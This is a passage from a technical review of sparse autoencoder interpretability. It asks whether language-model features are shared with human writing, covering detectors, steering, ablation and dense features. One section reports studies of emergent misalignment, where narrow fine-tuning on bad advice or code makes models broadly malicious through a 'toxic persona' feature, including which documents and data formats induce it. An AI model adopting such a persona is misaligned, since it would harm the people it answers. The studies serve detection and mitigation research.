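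The dictionaries do show that a common description is possible. If the models had little in common, encoders that select features separately would not agree on new text, even after training to agree. Ognev and colleagues also attached their finished dictionary to a model in which three of every four blocks use a different form of attention. The dictionary reconstructed that model 97% as well as a dictionary made specially for it, which is some evidence that the agreement isn't due to a standard transformer architecture.

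The best evidence for sense (c) comes from their control experiment, because its dictionaries were not trained to agree. Separate dictionaries for different models correlate at about 0.45, roughly halfway between the 0.14 for single coordinates and the 0.77 for two seeds of one model. So independently trained models seem to share many features, but they differ more than a change of seed would explain. The 0.77 comes from one pair of dictionaries for one model, so "halfway" is only a rough estimate.

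In the same study, many features that looked model-specific on a small sample no longer did on a larger one. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features in the common dictionary passed the usage threshold in only one model. On 100,000 tokens, just 305 of these were still specific to one model. Another 497 were shared, and almost all the rest fell below the threshold in every model. Other features now passed the threshold in only one model, which brought the total of model-specific features to 1,144.

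The researchers then took the 66 of these that showed little or no correlation between models and looked at the encoders' responses before any selection. Only 24 responded in a single model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma, whose activations are on a very different scale. The 24 make up 0.07% of the dictionary, but training had favoured shared features, so this figure is weak evidence of how many model-specific features the four models have.

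### Partly random dictionaries

Agreement between dictionaries would mean more if we knew that a dictionary recovers a model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

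When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Two dictionaries could therefore agree mainly because both found the most common features and missed the rest.

In a real model nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with three that were partly random:

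- *Frozen decoder.* The directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- *Frozen encoder.* The vectors that determine when features are active stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

On Gemma 2 2B, the partly random dictionaries scored close to the trained ones in the paper's main comparison: 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject without affecting others.

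The soft-frozen decoder usually did best, but its features can learn a lot even though they must stay close to their random starting directions. If a feature starts at direction s and the model's true feature lies in a perpendicular direction t, the feature can move to 0.8s + 0.6t, which has a similarity of 0.8 with its start and 0.6 with the true feature. The fully frozen versions fell further behind on some measures. They explained 58–60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained dictionary, and the frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62 on changing facts, compared with 0.72–0.74 for a trained one. But on detecting concepts, even a frozen decoder could match a trained one, at 0.70. With tens of thousands of random directions available, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

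These experiments test the dictionary, not the model. Gemma keeps its trained weights and the text is real, so whatever the model learned from people is present in the activations in every condition. If a partly random dictionary scores as well as a trained one, we can't conclude from the score that the trained dictionary found the model's features. The model may still have such features, and they may still have come from human text. The experiments on untrained networks discussed earlier test the opposite case, with a fully trained dictionary and a random model.

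Testing whether features recur across seeds should expose all three baselines. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so two frozen decoders with different seeds would have almost no matches. Two soft-frozen features that both moved as far as possible towards the same true feature would have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, below the usual threshold of 0.7. Frozen encoders would fail the encoder half of Paulo and Belrose's test. But if two frozen decoders had the same seed and size, every direction would match, even if they came from unrelated models with activations of the same width.

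## Comparing human-written with model-written text

Under (d), a feature is shared with human text if it is active about as often on human-written text as on model-written text. This comparison needs only one model and one dictionary. Researchers run both kinds of text through the model, record which features are active, and rank the features by how much their activity differs. But two collections of text differ in many ways besides authorship, and any of those differences can put a feature at the top of the list.

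### The writer and the reader

The model that processes the texts doesn't have to be the one that wrote them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) calls the processing model the "reader". If Gemma 2 2B reads essays by GPT-4o, every feature in the results belongs to Gemma. The results can show that GPT-4o repeats itself more than people do, but not that GPT-4o has a feature for repetition. The repetition may come from the prompt or the sampling settings rather than from GPT-4o's weights.

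The comparison will probably also miss any difference between the texts that has no feature in the reader's dictionary.

The features do describe the writer in one case, when a model rereads its own reply after exactly the same prompt. It then computes essentially the same activations as it did while writing. Without the original prompt, the activations can differ.

### A feature for full stops

To compare texts by a feature, researchers must reduce its values across many tokens to one number per text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used only the value at the last token. The paper tested whether sparse autoencoder features help to classify text, and one of its 113 datasets contained texts by people and by ChatGPT-3.5. A single feature from Gemma 2 9B separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it correctly ranked a random pair of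 texts, one from each group, 82% of the time.

The feature's automatic label mentioned statistical or numerical data, but the feature was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space.

A simplified calculation shows how large an AUC this can produce. Suppose the feature is active only on full stops and always equally strongly. Let a be the share of ChatGPT texts that end in a full stop and h the share of human texts that do. The feature ranks a pair correctly if only the ChatGPT text ends in one, and it has to guess if both do or neither does:

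AUC = a(1 − h) + ½[ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)] = ½ + (a − h)/2

An AUC of 0.82 requires a gap of 64 percentage points between the two shares, such as 90% against 26%. If the researchers cut every text to end at a full stop, both shares would be 100% and the AUC would fall to 0.5.

The score of 0.82 came from texts held out of training, but these were from the same dataset and so had the same endings. The autoencoder did not cause the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier directly on the activations, and it too responded most to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile.

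Text length can mislead in the same way. In that study, one feature identified each of three news topics with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently because the texts differed in length.

Using the whole text avoids the problem with endings but makes length matter more. Longer texts get higher totals if researchers add up a feature's activations, and they have more chances to produce a high value if researchers take the largest activation. A feature that is active on a random 1 in 1,000 tokens will be active somewhere in 10% of texts of 100 tokens and 39% of texts of 500 tokens. The share of tokens on which the feature is active does not have this bias.

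### Features common to many writers

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran Gemma 2 2B on texts from a 2025 competition on detecting machine-generated text, known as the COLING dataset. The model-written texts come from models ranging from older ones such as OPT and T0 to GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the dataset's domains include scientific papers, Wikipedia, Reddit, finance, medicine and student essays. They summed each feature's activations over each text and tested how well a simple threshold on the total separated human from model text. They used a second dataset, RAID, to check which features were sensitive to deliberate alterations such as misspellings and swapped synonyms.

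At layer 16, which gave the best results, they found some features that worked for many writers and domains, and others that worked for one family of models. They interpreted these features by reading the texts with the highest totals and by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to Gemma's activations while it writes:

x′ = x + λ A dᵢ

Here A is the feature's largest activation in a reference dataset, and λ ranged from −4 to 4. GPT-4o then described how the output changed.

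| Feature | Separates from human text | Texts with the highest totals | Effect of steering upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Many writers | Numbers, brackets and scientific-looking words out of place | Long, complicated sentences |
| 4645 | Many writers | Long, lively stories made of common phrases | Confident claims, even when speculative |
| 8264 | GPT-3.5 and later models | Wordy, obvious instructions | The same idea repeated |
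| 8689 | GPT-3.5 and later models | Wordy, obvious instructions | Too many synonyms |

Interpreting a feature from the texts where it has the highest totals often gives a different result from interpreting it by steering. Feature 1416 had its highest totals on scientific texts whose formulas had been lost in file conversion, but steering with it made Gemma's writing more philosophical. Steering shows how a direction changes Gemma's own writing, which may not be the property that separates human-written from model-written texts.

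Text length probably affected some of these results. The features that work for many writers did worse than guessing on the older Flan and T0 models. The T0 and T5 families wrote much shorter texts than the others, and a short text gets a low feature total whoever wrote it. Length may also help explain why a larger classifier that used all the features outperformed one trained on Gemma's activations. The researchers summed the features but averaged the activations, so only the features directly carried information about length.

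Kuznetsov and colleagues looked for features that track superficial properties. To find those sensitive to length, they compared the longest and shortest tenths of the human texts in each domain and kept only features that were among the ten most affected in every domain. Few of the features that mattered for detection appeared on this list or on similar ones for odd punctuation. Feature 8689 did, although the paper describes it as sensitive to sentence length in one place and lists it under a punctuation anomaly in another. The test is so strict, however, that a feature could track length in most domains and still be left off the list.

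Student essays and restaurant reviews were the hardest texts to classify. The researchers conclude that models are easy to detect when they write in their default style, and much harder when the prompt asks for informal, personal writing. A feature that separates human from model text may therefore be part of the model's default style and disappear under a different prompt.

### A detector made of features

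Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector from features with readable labels:

1. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on about 610,000 texts from the COLING dataset to tell human from model writing.
2. They trained sparse autoencoders on its activations at four layers, starting from published ones.
3. They had a Gemini model label each feature and then use the label to predict how active the feature would be in other texts. They kept features whose predicted and actual activity had a correlation above 0.7.
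4. They fitted a classifier that adds up a weighted score for each feature's largest activation in the text, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

They also built two versions that use features from Gemma without fine-tuning it for detection. The table gives the AUC on texts from the same sources as the training data and on three held-out collections.

| Detector | Same sources | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
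|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, without features | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Features of fine-tuned Gemma | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Features of ordinary Gemma, published autoencoders | 0.952 | 0.938 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Features of ordinary Gemma, autoencoders trained further on these texts | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

Fine-tuned Gemma worked best on familiar sources but did worse elsewhere, so it probably learned quirks of the training data. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, it caught 53% of the model-written texts in the COLING test set, while the best feature-based detector caught 89%. Dugan and colleagues suggest that ordinary Gemma had already learned features for AI-written text in pretraining. Such features would count as model-specific under (d) but as shared under (b). The researchers also warn that the held-out collections share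 domains with the training data, including arXiv and Wikipedia, so they only partly test performance on new text.

They trained separate detectors on peer reviews of machine-learning papers. The table shows how many human-written and model-written reviews activated some of the most influential features.

| Label | Counts towards | Human reviews | Model reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold heading | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
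| The word "potential" | GPT-4o | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama 3.1 70B | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | Human | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| "See" as a pointer to another passage | Human | 42,744 | 755 |

All the detectors trained on the reviews were nearly perfect, including one that used only counts of grammar and punctuation. Dugan and colleagues take this as a sign that something other than authorship makes the task too easy.

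The features from the COLING dataset show the problem more clearly. Those that counted towards "human" included commas at the start of a line, placeholders for web addresses, and Wikipedia category tags. Kuznetsov and colleagues had noticed the misplaced commas in the same dataset and thought file processing had introduced them. In ordinary Gemma, the features that counted towards "AI" included HTML code and software licences, which probably reflect the topics in the dataset.

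A feature's weight in a classifier also differs from what (d) measures. One COLING detector had two features for "such as", at different layers, and one counted towards "AI" while the other counted towards "human". This can happen because training sets all the weights together, so one feature can correct for another. To find out whether a feature is more active on model-written text, researchers need to directly compare its frequency in model-written and human-written text.

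Dugan and colleagues object to treating every formatting feature as spurious, because a format that models use consistently across contexts may be legitimate evidence of who wrote the text. That seems right for bold headings if GPT-4o uses them wherever it writes reviews. The argument doesn't apply to a comma that a file converter added at the start of a line, because no writer put it there.

The writers in these datasets are models from 2024 or earlier, so the lists may not describe how current models write.

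### Answers to the same prompts

Jiang and colleagues compared different models' answers to the same prompts, which removed one large source of error. They processed the answers with Llama 3.3 70B and a dictionary of 65,536 features trained on chatbot conversations. For each feature, they calculated the share of a model's answers that activated it and subtracted the highest share among the other models. They relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences and had a language model turn the labels into at most ten hypotheses. Another model then judged whether each answer had the proposed property.

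On 1,000 chat prompts, this method showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other models (by 20 percentage points) and more often invited further interaction (by 46 points). The judging step is useful because it tests the claim on the text itself, whereas a feature's label can be misleading. For example, when one model answered the same questions in different tones, the top feature for an imaginative tone had a label about groups gathering to share stories.

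They compared models only with each other, but the same method would work with people's answers to the prompts.

### Matching the texts

With human and model answers to the same n prompts, the natural measure for feature i is the average difference within pairs:

Dᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (mᵢⱼ − hᵢⱼ)

Here mᵢⱼ is the share of tokens in the model's answer to prompt j on which the feature is active, and hᵢⱼ is the same share for the person's answer. Other differences need their own controls.

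| Difference between the texts | How it misleads | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and topic | A feature for software licences looks like a feature for AI | Use the same prompts, in several styles |
| Length | Longer texts get higher totals and maximums | Use the share of tokens, and cut pairs to a similar length at the end of a sentence |
| Formatting and file processing | Stray commas and spaces identify the source | Clean both sets with the same program |
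| Final token | A full stop passes for a writing style | End every text with the same token, or leave the last token out |
| Choice of writer | One model's habit looks like a habit of all models | Test on model families left out of the search |

Matching can also remove real differences. If models write longer answers than people, cutting every pair to the same length hides this, and it may remove the closing offer of further help that many assistants add. Stripping all formatting would hide GPT-4o's bold headings. It is therefore best to report the result before and after each control, to show how much of the difference came from length or formatting.

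In the invented example, the "polite refusal" feature was 200 times as active on chatbot replies as on human writing. But people write web pages about all sorts of things, while chatbots regularly get requests they won't fulfil. The researcher could ask a group of people to reply to the same requests. If they declined as often and as politely as the chatbots, the feature would be about equally active in both sets of replies, and the requests would explain the original difference.

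Testing on unseen writers matters because patterns in one model's writing may not appear in another's. In the peer-review experiments, detectors trained on Llama's reviews generally did worse on reviews by Qwen, Claude and Gemini than detectors trained on GPT-4o's reviews. Dugan and colleagues suspect that Llama's style has less in common with the other models' styles. It would also help to include text written by base models, because a feature that is active on assistants' text but not on base models' text probably reflects assistant training rather than machine authorship in general.

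The human peer reviews date from 2016 to 2024, and some of the later reviewers may have used a chatbot. Their reviews would make features of model writing look more common in human writing than they are. Using only reviews from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would avoid this, but the models would then have to review the same older papers, or the human and model reviews would cover different years of research.

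## Whether the model uses the feature

Most of the comparisons so far concern where a feature comes from or which text it is active on, and don't show whether the model's later computation depends on it. A feature could match a pattern in human writing perfectly without affecting the model's predictions, and one that matches nothing in any text could still affect them on almost every token. The table below classifies features by whether the text contains the pattern (rows) and whether the model uses the feature (columns).

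| | Later layers depend on it | Later layers ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a pattern in human text | A Gemma-2-9B feature that raises the scores of words such as "freezer" and "chilled" | Wikipedia's citation syntax, in Heimersheim's imagined model that never saw Wikipedia |
| Matches no pattern in text | A direction that makes Gemma 2 2B's predictions more or less certain | A remnant of the random starting weights that no later layer reads (hypothetical) |

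### Removing a feature and adding it

To remove a feature, researchers subtract its contribution from the activation on each token and let the rest of the model run:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) subtracts several features from the activation at once. This leaves in place whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If researchers instead replaced the whole activation with a reconstruction that lacked those features, they would also be measuring the effect of the reconstruction error.

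A more drastic version removes everything along the feature's direction. Suppose x is (3, 1), the direction is (1, 0) and the feature's activation is 2. Subtracting the feature's contribution leaves (1, 1), while removing the direction leaves (0, 1). Removing the direction also deletes what other features contribute along it, so the measured effect can come from several features instead of one.

Steering, which adds a multiple of dᵢ to the activation, tests whether later layers respond to that direction. The output may change even if the model's activations never move along the direction without steering. Removal tests whether the model uses the direction in its normal operation, though it can miss a feature whose information is also available elsewhere in the activation.

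Both tests need a control, because almost any large change to an activation alters the output. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) requires a comparison with the same number of random directions. Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the dictionary is right, since partly random dictionaries changed single facts nearly as well as trained ones.

### Reading the effect from the weights

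Heimersheim wanted features to be recognisable from the model's weights, without the full dataset. Features are recognisable this way in small artificial models of superposition, because training has visibly adjusted the weights to them. He proposed a test in which a judge, who could use the weights and a single prompt, would try to tell five real features from five invented ones.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, come closest to meeting this demand. For each feature i and each token t in the vocabulary, they calculate two scores:

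input score = eᵢ · Eₜ

output score = norm(dᵢ) · Uₜ

Eₜ is the token's embedding, and Uₜ is the vector the model uses to score it as a possible next token. The function norm is the rescaling the model applies just before this scoring. A high input score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature makes the token more likely.

They also multiply dᵢ by the weights of the next attention layer, where each token's activation draws information from earlier tokens. This estimates whether an active feature changes which earlier tokens its token draws on, and whether it makes later tokens draw more on that token.

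Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. By output score, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B qualified. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over 50% in the last. These percentages depend on cut-offs they set at the median of one layer.

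They then removed 100 semantic features per layer, each on the prompt that activated it most, and measured how much the score of the feature's top token changed. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder of the same length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. In the last layers, the way they chose the features nearly guarantees this result mathematically, but in earlier layers it doesn't. Features selected for their role in attention also affected attention far more than their matched controls did.

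This meets only part of Heimersheim's demand. Researchers can use the weights to learn what some features do without a corpus, but they still have to search through text to find the prompt that activates a feature most. Liu and Deng also used other features from the same dictionary as controls, so they haven't tested whether the method can tell real features from invented ones. An invented feature could easily pass on the output side. If a researcher took the model's own output vector for "freezer" as the direction, words like "freezers" and "refrigeration" would probably score highly too.

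Another of Liu and Deng's results has a similar problem. In the Gemma models, the number of features with a specialised role in attention rises and falls every two layers, matching the alternation between layers that attend to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it. Llama's layers don't alternate this way, and the pattern is absent there. Liu and Deng conclude that the features inherit the model's structure. But their calculation uses the next layer's attention weights, so random directions might show the same pattern.

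In Gemma, features without a coherent set of top tokens generally interacted more strongly with attention than semantic features did. A researcher who kept only the features that are easy to name could therefore discard many that the model relies on.

### Features active on a large share of tokens

Some features are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens, and it is often hard to see what these tokens have in common. These "dense" features might be a by-product of training the autoencoder, and some researchers have added penalties to get rid of them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they belong to the model.

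They trained an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense features. They set the activations to zero within that subspace and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features. They repeated the experiment with two dictionary sizes.

The new dictionary had almost no dense features, far fewer than the control. If the training procedure always produced dense features, the new dictionary should have had them too. Sun and colleagues conclude that dense features reflect something in the activations themselves. Longer training also didn't reduce their number.

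This is convincing evidence that the dense subspace isn't a by-product of the autoencoder. It doesn't show that the model's training produced the subspace. Testing that would require repeating the experiment on a network with random weights. The experiment also doesn't show that later layers use the subspace, but the researchers tested this separately for some of the features.

Their clearest case is a pair of features with nearly opposite directions. Dense features often come in such pairs because a feature's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features to represent both directions along a line. This pair lies largely in directions that Gemma's output weights scale down to almost zero, yet removing it made the model's predictions more certain.

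The model divides each activation by its length before scoring the possible next tokens, so removing a part that doesn't directly affect the scores can still change the probabilities. Suppose the part that directly affects the scores has length 3 and a second part, perpendicular to it, has length 4. The total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the division shrinks the first part to 3/5 = 0.6. Without the second part, the total length is 3 and the first part becomes 1. If the gap between two tokens' scores is twice the first part, it grows from 1.2 to 2.0. With only these two tokens to choose from, the probability of the leading one rises from 77% to 88%.

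When Sun and colleagues removed the features but kept the rescaling factor fixed, the effect became much smaller, as this explanation predicts. So the model uses the direction to control its own certainty, which a person couldn't point to in the text. The feature could still be shared under (c), since other models with the same kind of rescaling may do something similar.

Several other features in these ignored directions had almost no effect on certainty. The researchers suspect these features do something else, such as marking the tokens where surplus attention goes. A removal test could miss a role like this because it covers only the effects that someone thought to measure.

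Another group of dense features seems to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of these features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Adding the direction of one feature in the pair moved Gemma's continuation towards the topic that feature had been active on in that text. For the pairs with the most reliable effects, a language model judging the results was undecided in 2–5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. Searching for a concept would not find such a feature's counterpart in another model, because the concept changes with the text.

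Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense features they found. They think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of ordinary features.

### Persona features: an old direction with a new strength

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, can make it behave maliciously on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o with a dictionary of 2.1 million features, which they had trained on the base model's activations. They worked in four steps:

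1. They ran the assistant on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned replies, before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or code.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each of these features to the original assistant to see whether it became misaligned, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned ones to see whether they recovered.
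4. They read the texts that most activated the ten features with the strongest effects.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment of the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although measured misalignment was still zero.

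Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model learned many personas from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. A malicious persona makes bad advice more probable, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that persona and makes its other behaviors more likely too. This fits the persona selection model, the idea that later training selects among characters the base model can already simulate. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment. The reward is a single number and contains no example of malice, so this result suggests that the model already had a representation of malice.

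The dictionary is weaker evidence about origin. As in the transfer tests, a base model's dictionary could use a combination of old features to describe a concept that fine-tuning created. Wang and colleagues accept that longer fine-tuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

In a follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features that had become weaker. The feature that weakened most is active on explanatory and instructional web pages, and in conversations it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's message. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when researchers subtracted them from the original assistant. A test that only subtracted these features could have missed their importance.

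Under (b), these features are shared, and their patterns also occur in ordinary web text. Their level of activity on an everyday question is specific to the fine-tuned model, and this difference in strength changes the model's behaviour.

### Persona features in open models

Arditi and Chen partly replicated the result on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025). Removing ten features from a single layer of each misaligned model significantly reduced the rate of misaligned replies, though not to zero, and the replies stayed coherent.

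Their evidence about origin is weaker than OpenAI's because they trained the dictionaries on the chat models. About 30% of the text used to train the dictionaries was chatbot conversations, and 0.5% was misaligned examples. In a preliminary comparison, a dictionary trained only on pretraining text yielded fewer relevant features. The researchers were surprised that many of the same features became stronger after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. An increase in activation is therefore not enough to identify a cause.

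Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field. They studied four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. From the features that had changed most, they selected 126 by label, and 25 of these caused coherent misalignment when added to an aligned model. Features drawn at random from the most-changed ones almost never did. Adding one feature to Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned replies 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. How much a feature had changed didn't predict how strongly it steered the model.

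They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. Many were about villains, manipulation and domination. The models' developers haven't published their pretraining text, so the researchers used an open collection instead. A document that activates a feature isn't necessarily one the model learned it from.

The fine-tuning experiments with these documents complicate the idea that the features simply come from human text. Training on replies that preserved the documents' wording as far as possible didn't produce coherent misalignment. The best result for Gemma 3 27B was 4.6% misaligned replies, with 32% of all replies incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents raised the misalignment rate to 10.4%, with incoherence below 10%. With questions and answers based on random documents,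 the misalignment rate was 4.0%.

The documents' subject and form therefore both matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that model-written dialogue does this efficiently. They can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing is responsible. Training on human-written answers about the same subjects would help distinguish these explanations.

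### Constructions that no linguist recognises

Persona features have clear effects on behaviour, but in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (Dunn and Eida, 2025), the evidence for a model-specific concept comes mainly from a classifier. A construction is a grammatical pattern with its own meaning, such as the passive, or the odd word order in "a terrible five weeks". Linguists often test whether a model has learned a construction by training a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise it from the model's activations. Dunn and Eida tried this test on constructions that don't exist.

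The researchers collected 100 sentences for each of five ordinary constructions, ran them through Pythia-1.4B, and averaged each sentence's activations over the last two layers. They then used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to divide the sentences of each construction into two groups with similar activations. A probe could tell the two groups apart with an F-score of 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. It did worse on the real constructions, with scores of 0.79 to 0.93. When the researchers read the sentences, they found no grammatical difference between the groups. For example, "He bought a gatehouse" and "He bought a postcard" were in different groups.

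They conclude that the model "hallucinates" constructions. But the groups come from the same vectors that the probe reads, which makes a high score likely whatever the groups mean. K-means puts a sentence with vector x in the first group if x is closer to that group's centre μ₁ than to the other centre μ₂:

‖x − μ₁‖² < ‖x − μ₂‖²

Multiplying this out gives

2x · (μ₁ − μ₂) > ‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₂‖²

This boundary is flat, the kind a linear probe learns. If the vectors vary mainly along a few directions for any reason, such as topic, style or a mixture of things, a modest number of sentences is enough to find the boundary. Dunn and Eida report that sentence length alone doesn't explain the groups. They also repeated the test after subtracting the vector for a shuffled version of each sentence, which should remove much of the vocabulary's influence, but the new groups again came from the vectors that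 the probe read.

Their other experiment avoids this circularity. They gave GPT-4 six sentences of the same construction and asked it to pick the three that belonged to an invented one, such as the "Reverted Focus construction". Its groupings were 90–95% consistent across different example sentences, whatever the invented name. The paper gives no chance level. Each of the 100 prompts used six sentences from a pool of 100, so an average pair of sentences appears together only about 0.3 times. Most pairs that appear at all appear only once and can't be inconsistent, so the score means little unless it excludes them.

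The study is good evidence for Dunn and Eida's more cautious conclusion that a successful probe can't confirm that a construction exists. For Pythia, it shows that a set of sentences is separable, but not yet that the model has a corresponding concept. Researchers could test whether the model uses the distinction by removing the direction μ₁ − μ₂ and checking whether the model's predictions change more than when they remove a random direction. They would have to do this before the last two layers, because hardly any computation that could depend on the direction happens after them.

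Even if the model used the distinction, it might have learned it from people. Dunn and Eida note that an unfamiliar construction could belong to a dialect or register that linguists haven't described. Writers can also follow statistical patterns they never noticed, and a model trained on their text could learn them.
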